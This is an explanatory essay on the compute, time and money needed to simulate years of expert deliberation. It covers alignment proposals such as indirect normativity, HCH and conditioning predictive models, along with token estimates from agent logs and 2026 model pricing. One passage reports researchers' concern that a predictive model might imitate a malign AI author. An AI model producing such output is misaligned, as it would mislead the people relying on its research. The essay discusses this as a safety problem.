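# The compute and wall-clock costs of simulating years of expert deliberation

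## What does it mean to simulate years of expert deliberation, and who has proposed it?

Simulated deliberation means using a computer to obtain the conclusions that skilled people would reach if they could think about a question for years or centuries. The idea comes mostly from research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Several writers in that field worried that its hardest questions would need more thinking than anyone had time for, and proposed having a machine do the rest.

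Suppose a government wants to know whether a design for a very capable AI system is safe to switch on. Its specialists estimate that answering properly would take a thousand expert-years, such as fifty people working for twenty years. The government has six months, but it can rent a great many computers and has an AI model about as good at this research as the specialists. Whether it can get a thousand expert-years of work from the model depends partly on the price and partly on whether that much work can be done in six months at any price.

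An expert-year is 2,000 working hours of thinking by a skilled researcher, or the machine work that replaces it. Text is the most convenient unit for converting those hours into computation, because both people and language models can produce it. Language models read and write in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. An expert who thought aloud for the whole working year at 130 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, would produce 15.6 million words, or about 21 million tokens. The reference case therefore equates one expert-year with 21 million tokens of generated text. This convention is crude, since nobody knows how much of an expert's thinking a transcript would capture. Under it, the government's question comes to about 21 billion tokens. Producing them requires inference, which means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.

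### Emulation, prediction and written reasoning

People use the word "simulate" for three quite different operations, and some of the disagreement about cost comes from mixing them up.

Whole-brain emulation would copy the structure of a particular person's brain into software and then simulate its activity moment by moment. The computer might run faster than the brain did, but it could not skip any steps, so simulating a thousand years of thought would require computing all thousand years. Nobody can do this for a human being. In *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, an online forum for alignment research, Mitchell Porter complained that people were planning as if they could. He said they assumed one function that turns a researcher into a program and another that asks the program to solve the problem, and treated the combination as a strategy. He expected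 that anyone able to emulate a whole brain would most likely have nonhuman AI already, and events since then have supported him.

A model can sometimes predict the outcome of a process without simulating each step. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for protein structure, predicts the shape of a folded protein without simulating the folding. Prediction was already the standard answer to Porter in 2012. He thought that if an AI were told to do what emulated researchers would advise after 500 years, it would simply report that it needed a computer a billion times more powerful. Someone replied that a probabilistic answer would do and should need far less computing power, since people make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow and a strong AI should be able to do the same.

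How much computation prediction saves depends on whether the outcome has regularities that a shorter calculation can exploit. A colleague can often guess what a committee will decide, but if the committee is going to spend a century factoring a 600-digit number, the colleague cannot predict the factors without doing the factoring. Research seems to contain both kinds of problem, and nobody has measured the proportions.

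Current AI models use written reasoning. The model writes an intermediate step, reads it back, and writes the next, for as long as its operators allow. The "years" measure only the human work that the text replaces, and nobody copies a brain. Every token requires computation. The reference case of 21 million tokens applies directly to written reasoning. It does not apply to emulation, where the computation needed depends on the detail of the brain model, or to prediction, which has no fixed token count.

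### The proposals, from 2012 to 2026

The earliest proposal involves the longest deliberation, though on paper none of it has to be run. Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal for a powerful AI with mathematical precision. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying what an AI should value by describing a procedure that would find out, instead of listing the values. Christiano's procedure starts with measurements of one human brain. A brute-force search finds a program that explains the measurements, which amounts to an emulation of the person. The definition then places the emulated person in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer, where they can build a pleasant world, recruit a community of other emulations, and take as long as they like. At the end the process outputs a number, which the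 AI's goal is to maximize.

Christiano offered this as the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a summary he posted on LessWrong, he described its appeal as handing the philosophical work to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

Nobody could run this deliberation, since it assumes a computer with no limits, but nobody has to. The definition fixes which answer is correct, just as "the googolth digit of pi" names a definite digit that no one has calculated, and the AI acts on its best estimate of that answer. Christiano put the idea more compactly in another short essay, *Indirect decision theory*. He defines U′(*a*) as how good he would judge an action *a* to be "after an idealized process of reflection", and the AI picks the action with the highest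 expected value of U′. Because it uses an expected value, an AI that is unsure what the reflection would conclude can still weigh the possibilities, just as a person can decline to torture someone without first finishing moral philosophy. The AI therefore needs only the compute and time to make a useful estimate, which might be small.

One reader on LessWrong granted that the AI need not run the program in principle but thought it might have to in practice, in which case it might consume the universe for computing power. Another objection was that a definition can specify an answer without making it easy to estimate. For example, the definition could replace the brain measurements with a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original. An unlimited search would still recover the measurements, so the goal would stay the same, but a real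 AI could learn nothing from the definition about the person's views on torture or anything else.

The reply was that the AI could use what people already know about one another, asking them if necessary. This is probably right for torture, but it does not help the government with its thousand-year question, because nobody knows the answer.

Christiano's later construction, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), uses many people instead of one person thinking alone. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers any sub-question exactly as that same person would if they had the same machine. Evan Hubinger, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), described the result as "a massive tree of humans consulting each other". An engineer deciding whether a bridge is safe might ask one copy of herself about the wind loads and another about the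 steel, and each copy could consult further copies. No single person in the tree needs to think for long, but the number of people multiplies at every level. Some researchers have treated the whole tree as a stand-in for one person thinking for thousands of years, though nothing in its structure guarantees that the two are equivalent.

The ideal tree is infinitely deep, so nobody can compute it in full. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) introduced Iterated Amplification, a training method that approaches it in stages. A human expert H works on a question with several copies of the current model X, and X learns from the team's answers instead of H's alone. The improved copies then assist H in the next round, and H's job gradually turns into coordinating them. Each round adds one layer of consultation. The method still computes a good deal of deliberation, but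 spreads it over many rounds and does much of it before anyone poses the final question. The hope is that the trained model can quickly give answers that the team needed many steps to find, though this looks doubtful for problems like factoring.

In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn proposed a more direct route using language models. He imagined a model so good at predicting text that it could take a description of any world and continue with what people there would really write. In his "Patient Research" proposal, the prompt describes a world where, in the year 2000, humanity bans research into more capable machine learning, makes chips with more than 10,000 transistors controlled substances, and agrees to spend 2% of GDP on the alignment problem. These arrangements last 2,000 years. In the year 4000 researchers finish a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, with proofs,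 and over the next century machine proof checkers and independent readers confirm it. The prompt ends where the text of the book should begin, so that the model would write it.

Jermyn did not specify whether the model must work through those two millennia. One commenter, citing AlphaFold, asked why it would simulate anything. If it did, the commenter asked, would it represent economies, people, cells or molecules, and would it start in 2000 or only when someone sat down to write the book? The amount of compute needed depends on the answers. If the 2% of GDP paid for just a million researchers, two thousand years of their work would be two billion expert-years, or about 42 quadrillion tokens, two million times as many as the government's question would take. A shortcut would have to be enormous to matter, and it would still have to produce valid mathematics. Jermyn planned to run the proofs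 through checkers built in our own world, which would reject a passage that merely resembles a proof.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, brought the idea closer to actual language models. They too wanted to extract "the outputs of long serial research processes". In one of their examples, a user gives the model an observation of a researcher starting a project and asks for an observation from a year later, so the model has to infer what happened in between. They expected the model to represent the people producing the text in some detail and distant events more roughly, since extra detail brings diminishing returns.

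Hubinger and colleagues also thought that competitive use of such models would very likely require sequential reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps. This splits one hard prediction into many easier ones and gives the model more computation to work with. If a good forecast of a year's research requires the model to write out much of that year's reasoning, the forecast will take correspondingly more computation. They also proposed a shorter period than Jermyn did. Their ceiling was what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years.

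The safety objections are serious but mostly separate from the cost. Hubinger and colleagues mainly worried that a model asked for implausibly good research might treat a malign AI as the likely author, and so predict that AI's output. This danger grows the further ahead the model predicts, so they considered running many short predictions in parallel. They also warned against feeding the output of one prediction into the next, which rules out an obvious way of building a long deliberation from short ones.

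The automated researchers that laboratories are now building don't use the imaginary world. In September 2026 OpenAI reached its goal of creating an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set that goal in October 2025, along with the goal of "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Such a system has to compute all of its deliberation. In the reference case, three eight-hour days of thought come to about 250,000 tokens, and the deliberation on the government's question is about 80,000 times as long.

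### Why money and clock time are separate constraints

A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose a model has to decide whether a proof with ten lemmas is correct. Checking each lemma takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and judging whether the lemmas fit together takes another 2,000, so the total work is 12,000 tokens.

One copy of the model could do all of this in a single chain, a line of reasoning in which each step can depend on every earlier one. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the chain would take two minutes. If ten copies instead checked the ten lemmas at the same time, the checking would take ten seconds, and one copy could then make the final judgment in twenty seconds, for a total of half a minute. The 3,000 tokens that must still be generated one after another are the critical path, the longest sequence of steps that cannot overlap. Ninety more copies would not help unless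 someone found a way to divide the checking of a single lemma.

A cautious user might run the entire procedure five times and take the majority verdict. Doing all five runs at once raises the work to 60,000 tokens but barely lengthens the critical path. Several chains whose results are compared, merged or put to a vote form an ensemble. Jermyn similarly suggested sampling several textbooks from slightly different histories and checking them against each other.

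Before the last copy can judge the proof, it has to read ten reports of 1,000 tokens each. These must fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, and reading them uses computation too. Generated tokens are those the model writes one after another, while processed tokens also include everything it reads or rereads. The difference hardly matters in a ten-lemma proof, but a chain that runs for an expert-year may outgrow its window, and the model then has to continue from notes, as a researcher does.

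The monetary cost depends on the total amount of work. Ignoring the cost of reading, 12,000 tokens cost about the same whether ten copies of a model write them in parallel or one copy writes them all in sequence. Wall-clock time depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. The time a chain needs because of that ordering is called its serial latency.

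In the government's case, the deadline is six months, or about 16 million seconds. If its thousand expert-years form one unbroken chain, the model must write about 1,300 tokens a second to finish on time. At 100 tokens a second it would need six and a half years, which could be shortened only by running the chain faster, not by adding more computers of the same kind. If the question instead splits into a thousand independent chains of one expert-year each, the same 21 billion tokens take less than two and a half days at that speed per chain, for nearly the same cost. Cost can also be the obstacle. An ensemble of ten thousand such answers would be ready within two and a half days, given enough machines, but would cost ten thousand times as much. Real research presumably falls somewhere between one unbroken chain and a thousand independent ones, since some results can be worked out separately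 and others depend on earlier results.

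## How much computation is one year of expert thought?

The 21 million tokens in the reference case are based on how fast people talk, which is a questionable measure of how much they think. Researchers have also tried two other methods. One estimates how much arithmetic a computer would have to do to match the brain. The other uses logs to count the tokens that AI agents use on tasks that take people a known amount of time. Agents are models that repeatedly run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. The brain-based estimate is more than a thousand times as large as the speech-based one, and the log-based estimate falls in between. Better measurement would not remove most of this difference, because the methods count different things.

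### Starting from the brain

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He measured computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The method he trusted most estimates how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do, and it gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina. He calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information.

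Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and he gave less than a 10% chance that the job needs more than 10²¹. An expert-year of 2,000 hours lasts 7.2 million seconds, so his central figure gives

10¹⁵ × 7.2 million ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations.

The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives anything from 7 × 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²³.

This figure covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumed that the computer had enough memory and could access it fast enough, although he recognized that these are often the real bottleneck. He did not estimate how hard it would be to create the software, and he noted that training a system takes far more computation than running it. He also estimated how much computation would be enough, which may be much more than the minimum needed. For example, a brain uses some of its capacity for seeing, walking and balancing, which a machine that only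 does research could leave out.

The 2,000-hour figure is favourable to emulation because it leaves out sleep and time off, and nobody knows whether an emulated researcher could think clearly without them. Running the emulation for all 8,760 hours of the year would raise the total to about 3 × 10²² operations.

### Starting from speech

To turn the 21 million tokens of the reference case into operations, we need to know the size of the model. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many recent models use only some of them for any one token. Each of these active parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so

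operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) needed an estimate of the size of OpenAI's GPT-5 for *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* Their institute, Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing and AI, put it at 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At 100 billion, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations and the expert-year takes about 4 × 10¹⁸. These figures leave out the extra computation for referring back to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.

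The brain-based figure is about 1,700 times as large. Someone talking at 130 words a minute produces nearly three tokens a second, so Carlsmith's estimate implies that the brain performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per spoken token, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ per token for the model. The model may be more efficient because it doesn't have a body to control. The transcript may also leave out most of the speaker's thinking.

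Epoch AI considered speech and writing too low a measure because people think much more than they say. It used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A year of 250 such days comes to 61 million tokens, nearly three times the reference case. This estimate still assumes that people think in words. A geometer picturing a surface, or a programmer who glances at a page of code and feels that something is wrong, may do a lot of useful thinking without words.

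Other errors inflate the estimate. Few people could keep up a continuous stream of relevant inner speech for eight hours, and researchers spend much of the day reading, waiting and forgetting. Models also do work that isn't written out, performing 200 billion operations to produce each token. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 can translate a text in far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. On a hard programming problem, it may need many more. Speech is therefore a convenient unit for measuring an expert-year, but it gives no reason to expect that a model could do the year's work in 21 million tokens.

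### Starting from agent logs

Agent logs let us estimate how many tokens a day of expert work takes without defining what thought consists of. If an agent can do a job that takes a person a day, we can treat the agent's token count as equivalent to that day. But the logs contain two very different counts, and confusing them can make the estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred.

In each round, an agent's model can use only the text it is sent, so the software resends the whole history every time. Suppose an agent works for 100 rounds, and in each round the model writes 500 tokens and its tools return another 500. The model writes 50,000 tokens in total. Leaving aside its instructions, it rereads nothing in the first round, 1,000 tokens in the second, 2,000 in the third and 99,000 in the last. This adds up to 4.95 million tokens, or 99 for each one written. Doubling the number of rounds would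 double the writing but roughly quadruple the rereading, until the history filled the context window and the software had to shorten it.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, saw the effect in eight models working on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning question takes, mostly because the same material was repeatedly fed back into the models. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, logged 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five coding tasks and found that the model generated only 2.7% of the tokens it processed.

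Rereading takes much less arithmetic than these ratios suggest. A provider can store in a cache the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and Smékal found that 96.3% of the input came from such a cache. The model then does the full computation only for new input and the tokens it generates. Cached text still takes up memory, and the model must attend to it.

#### How many tokens make a working day?

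A rough estimate that circulated in 2026 puts an eight-hour day of analyst work at 7 to 30 million processed tokens, or 1.75 to 7.5 billion a year. The estimate deserves some suspicion because nobody counted the tokens. An analyst firm had given a handful of jobs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at a cost of $7 to $30 for each eight hours of human work, and someone divided that cost by the firm's average price of about a dollar per million tokens.

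The firm chose those jobs to illustrate how much agents could save, so they probably took fewer tokens than most. It also reported using just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or almost 60 billion a year. If the estimate is right, the agents were doing the work of 8 to 34 extra analysts for every employee. That is possible, but it seems more likely that an ordinary day's work takes more tokens than the examples did, or that many of the tokens were wasted.

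RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR, has better data because someone counted the tokens. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes its averages for an eight-hour agent run: about 29 million tokens of input and 499,000 of output. Over 250 days, that comes to 7.4 billion processed tokens, at the top of the analyst range, and 125 million generated ones. But an agent doesn't necessarily do in eight hours what a person does. On RE-Bench, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so a full human day of progress might take more than one run.

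Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark compares finished work instead, by having a model rebuild an entire program without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At the analyst firm's price for the same model, $251 would buy about 250 million processed tokens, which implies 0.7 to 6 billion tokens for a working year. The model may have seen the original program in training, although it rebuilt several other programs that it did not appear to have memorized. Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens per attempt for the medium and large programs on its public leaderboard, which is more than most of these estimates for a whole year.

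A few billion processed tokens a year therefore looks about right for work that agents can already do. The number of generated tokens is less certain. The analyst firm's coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote. At that ratio, a year of work would involve only 6 to 25 million generated tokens, a range that includes the reference case. RE-Bench gives six times the reference case. The RE-Bench figure is probably the better guide for research, because the 300-to-1 ratio came from the firm's general use of a coding agent, not from the analyst jobs.

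The RE-Bench estimate depends heavily on caching. If 96.3% of its input had come from a cache, as in Smékal's runs, each day would have needed full computation for 1.1 million input tokens and half a million output tokens. A year of such days would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Without caching, it would take about 1.5 × 10²¹, which is within a factor of five of the brain-based figure.

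#### How far can such a conversion stretch?

How long a problem takes a person is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues compared their agents' token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a person. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 means the two put the problems in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. About one in fifteen problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Token use could also differ by a factor of 30 between runs on the same problem, though the highest-use run typically took about twice as many tokens as the lowest.

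Cost also depends on how the agents are set up. Smékal's agents cost almost five times as much per run at the highest thinking effort as at the lowest, on the same tasks. Giving them only a bare description of the problem, instead of a full specification, raised spending by another 30% on average and by 115% on one task. A research question that takes a thousand expert-years also lacks a full specification.

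The human times in this comparison are also not quite an expert's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour task in its tests is closer to eight hours for a new hire or an outside contractor than for a professional who knows the project. An expert who already has the context would finish sooner, so an hour of the expert's time would correspond to a larger piece of work and to more tokens.

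Multiplying a day by 250 also assumes that the last day of the year is as productive as the first. METR (2026) tested this kind of assumption on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. The best agents made real progress at first, but by the time spending reached about $3,000, people were getting more for the same money. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of human work, or one hundredth of an expert-year. Most of the agents' money went on experiments rather than tokens, and METR thought its setup wasteful. Still, the logs mainly support a conversion for days and weeks of work, so any figure for a year is an extrapolation.

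### Epoch AI's count of digital workers

In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI combined all three methods to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its existing hardware, counting only tasks its models could already do.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day. Using press reports, it put OpenAI's inference capacity at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It assumed that the chips ran at 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, which gave about 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations a token, that is enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. As a check, it multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for outside developers, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. Epoch AI found this comparable to the 35 trillion a day from Google's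 models, but Google's figure counts all tokens processed, not just those produced, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

Epoch AI then divided this total by the number of tokens in a human working day. The inner-speech figure of 240,000 tokens gave about 80 million workers. Epoch AI made a second estimate from METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work. That comes to 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI counted all of these tokens as generated, but METR's data give only a single total for each run, so some may be tokens the model reread. Combining the two methods produced a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

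Epoch AI compared this with an older approach that divides a company's computing power by that of a brain. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so 10²⁵ operations would support only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI called this around 500 times smaller than its own result, but its estimate of 7 million workers is only 70 times larger. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million. Denain and colleagues still wrote "tens of millions" in their abstract, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier draft.

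Some of the remaining factor of 70 comes from working hours, because the brains in this calculation run around the clock while the digital workers represent eight-hour days. If the brains also worked eight hours, the hardware would support about 350,000 of them and the gap would shrink to 20. That remaining factor of 20 comes from the computation per worker. A brain performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations in eight hours, while 10²⁵ operations shared among 7 million digital workers leave 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for each. The token methods give more workers because they count only the computation for the text a model needs on tasks it can do, while the brain method counts the computation for everything a brain does.

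Epoch AI's median implies about 680 million tokens and 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations for a full expert-year. That operation count is roughly four times the RE-Bench figure with caching. Milkweed used prices to estimate that an hour of expert labour takes about half an hour on one H100, while Epoch AI's numbers imply 12 minutes. Both estimates are imprecise and depend on METR's tests, but they are fairly close despite starting from different quantities.

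Estimates of the number of workers go out of date much faster than estimates of the computation per worker. By October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) was writing about hundreds of millions of agents, which is more than the number of workers in the United States.

### Could a predictor skip most of the work?

The estimates so far assume that a hundred expert-years take a hundred times as much computation as one. Some supporters of prediction-based proposals such as Jermyn's expect computation to grow more slowly, because a predictor might jump ahead instead of computing every step. Astronomers, for example, can work out where a planet will be in a century without tracing every orbit. If the computation needed to predict research grew with the square root of the time covered, a thousand expert-years would take only about 32 times as much as one.

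The usual reply is that a simulation of thought may be unable to skip steps. If part of the model represents the state of a person's brain and advances it six milliseconds at a time, ten minutes of thought take 100,000 steps and a thousand days take about 14 billion. The later steps require no less computation than the early ones. There might be no faster method, or training might fail to find it.

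Theoretical computer science supports this reply in the worst case. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will output after a given number of steps while using far fewer steps itself. But researchers aren't arbitrary programs, and people are predictable in many ways, so the theorem leaves open how much of their research could be computed in far fewer steps.

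A shortcut may also exist but require knowledge that the person doing the computation lacks. One example is a computation that squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a very large number *n*, and repeats this a billion times. Anyone who knows the prime factors of *n* can skip almost all of the steps. People who don't know them have to do the squarings one after another, because nobody has published a comparable shortcut for them. Research may often be like this. Someone who already had the right theory of safe AI design could answer the government's thousand-year question in an afternoon, but most of the thousand years would presumably be spent finding that theory.

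Training data are another difficulty. A model trained to predict ten minutes of thought has seen only the states of mind that arise in ten minutes. If people think differently after three years on a problem, this is a serious limitation, because the model may have few examples of that thinking to learn from. It need not matter if longer thought just repeats the same operations, as long multiplication does. Language models are also trained on papers that took years to write, which helps, but a paper leaves out most of the work behind it.

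Reducing the computation for each year of thought by a fixed share is much easier than changing how the total grows with the number of years. An AI that avoids meetings, forgetting and half the dead ends might need only a tenth of the computation for each year, but a thousand years would still take a thousand times as much as one. MirrorCode shows this kind of saving in human time, but it does not show that the second month of a project takes less computation than the first.

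The logs also reveal little about how token use grows with the length of a task. The problems that Bai and colleagues studied rarely take a person more than four hours, and token use rises only loosely with human time. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, estimates that the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years of progress on METR's tests. The tasks became much longer over the same period, so the number of tokens per human hour could have risen or stayed constant. Rereading makes token use grow faster than the length of the task until the context window is full, and learned shortcuts would make it grow more slowly.

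The figures below therefore grow in proportion to the number of expert-years. The low figures come from speech and the middle ones from RE-Bench. Both calculate operations for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and the middle ones also assume Smékal's rate of caching. The high figures use Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, so they have no token count. A larger model would raise the low and middle operation counts in proportion to its active parameters. The reference case is the low one, and readers who trust the agent logs more can multiply its generated tokens by six.

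| Estimate | 1 expert-year | 100 expert-years | 1,000 expert-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: generated tokens | 21 million | 2.1 billion | 21 billion |
| Low: operations | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Middle: generated tokens | 125 million | 12.5 billion | 125 billion |
| Middle: processed tokens | 7.4 billion | 740 billion | 7.4 trillion |
| Middle: operations | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²² |
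| High: operations | 7 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10²³ | 7 × 10²⁴ |

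## What would the computation cost, and is there enough of it?

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, at three rates. Generated tokens cost the most. Fresh input, meaning text the model has not processed before, costs a quarter or a fifth as much. Text that the provider already holds in a cache is 20 to 50 times cheaper again. The bill is then

cost = attempts × (generated tokens × output price + fresh input × input price + cached input × cache price).

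An attempt is one complete run at the problem. If a model succeeds half the time and its users can recognize a success, they will need two attempts on average. Nobody knows the success rate for work that would take an expert a year, so the prices below cover a single attempt. Anyone who expects to need ten attempts can multiply by ten.

### What an expert-year costs in December 2026

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the company's strongest generally available model at $8 per million fresh input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, except that cached text costs more. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs half as much, even though its price doubled on December 1, when a promotion listed in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* ended. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model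 with publicly downloadable weights, is far cheaper, at $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and double that at busy hours, according to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

The table applies these prices to the two token counts for an expert-year. The speech-based case has 21 million generated tokens and no input tokens. The log-based case uses the RE-Bench averages, which come to 125 million generated tokens and 7.25 billion input tokens over 250 days. At the caching rate Smékal measured, about 270 million of those input tokens are uncached and the other 7 billion are cached.

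| Model | Fresh input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | 1 expert-year, speech | 1 expert-year, logs | 1,000 expert-years, speech | 1,000 expert-years, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $840 | $8,500 | $840,000 | $8.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $840 | $9,900 | $840,000 | $9.9 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $420 | $5,000 | $420,000 | $5 million |
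| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (off-peak) | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $13 | $140 | $13,000 | $140,000 |

For Fable 5.2, the log-based year divides into about $5,000 for writing, $2,100 for fresh input and $1,400 for rereading.

Other evidence gives similar yearly costs. The analyst firm's jobs cost $7 to $30 a day, or $1,750 to $7,500 a year. The $251 run in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit implies $740 to $6,300 a year. Denain and colleagues priced an hour's worth of human software work at $1 to $10 for GPT-5, or $2,000 to $20,000 for 2,000 hours. That is probably too high, because they charged every token at the output rate.

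Two reports of agents left running for long periods suggest that RE-Bench is not an outlier. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, says in The Star's *More more more tech workers max out their AI use* (2026) that one full-time agent uses 700 million tokens a week. If it runs nonstop, that is 8.3 billion tokens in 2,000 hours, close to the RE-Bench total. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, the software developer Peter Steinberger ran 100 coding agents for 30 days and used 603 billion tokens. Most of the $1.3 million paid for extra speed. Without it, each agent would have cost about $3,000 a month, or $8,300 for 2,000 hours if they ran day and night. However, an hour of agent running time may not equal an hour of expert work.

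Even the brain-based estimate looks affordable in theory. Denain and colleagues report that OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025, and they thought it had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, which implies roughly $1.35 per chip-hour. At the efficiency they assumed, the 7 × 10²¹ operations of a brain-based expert-year would take one chip about 340 days and cost about $11,000. These figures exclude the software and any delays in fetching data from memory.

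A customer who can wait could pay less than the table suggests. Anthropic's September 2026 rate card, which covers its previous models, lists batch jobs at half price. OpenAI takes 30% off its newest models for background requests due within two hours and 40% off for those due within eight. These discounts suit a project with many independent pieces much better than one long chain. A chain of 250,000 rounds would take 228 years if each round took the full eight hours.

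The DeepSeek row's figure of $140 per expert-year may understate the cost, because the formula accounts for the price of tokens but not their quality. A weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts, or may never reach the answer. The top three rows are therefore a safer guide for the government's thousand-year question. In the log-based case, their totals are between $5 million and $10 million.

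### How rereading takes over the bill

Those totals depend on keeping the model's working history short. In the earlier example, an agent works for 100 rounds, writing 500 tokens and getting 500 back from its tools in each. At Fable 5.2 prices, the writing costs $2.00 and the tool results cost $0.40. Rereading the history would cost $39.60 at the full input price, or 94% of the bill, but costs only $0.99 at the cache price.

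Caching delays the point at which rereading the history costs more than writing, but doesn't prevent it. Writing 500 tokens costs two cents, and so does rereading 100,000 cached tokens, so a round that writes 500 tokens costs more to read than to write once the history passes 100,000 tokens. After 1,000 rounds, writing and tool results have cost $24 and cached rereading $100. Without the cache, the rereading would have cost about $4,000.

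An expert-year of 125 million generated tokens would take 250,000 rounds at 500 tokens a round. If the context window could hold all those tokens, rereading them from cache each round would alone cost more than $6 million.

Summarizing prevents this. Suppose the agent stops whenever its history reaches 100,000 tokens, writes a 10,000-token summary, and continues from that. Over 1,000 rounds, rereading costs about $11, and making and loading ten summaries costs about $5. The total falls from $124 to $40. At that rate an expert-year costs about $10,000, close to the log-based figure in the table. However, the agent loses whatever the summaries leave out, and in a thousand-year project it would have to summarize its summaries many times.

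Real sessions look much like the example. Willison (2026), a programmer who publishes notes on AI tools, logged a 52-minute session in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex built a game. The session used 32.5 million cached input tokens, 700,000 uncached input tokens and 148,000 output tokens, and would have cost $23.28 at the prices of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's current prices, the cached tokens would account for slightly more than half the cost. DeepSeek also says cache charges are a large share of what agents cost, and it designed V4.1-Flash to store its cache in a quarter of the chip memory the previous generation needed. The off-peak price for cached tokens fell from $0.007 per million, as listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, to $0.003.

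Caches also expire. OpenAI sells storage for 30 minutes or 12 hours, and charges more for the longer period. A research agent that waits three days for an experiment will have to reread its history at full price. For a history of 500,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, that costs $4 instead of 10 cents. Doing this once hardly matters, but an agent that reread its history at full price after every small experiment would lose most of the benefit of caching.

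A budget for such a project needs a wide margin, because Bai and colleagues found that the costliest problems also varied most in cost from run to run. Asking the agent for an estimate beforehand doesn't help much, since models consistently underestimate what they will spend, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which reported on the same research.

### Would the same thinking be cheaper next year?

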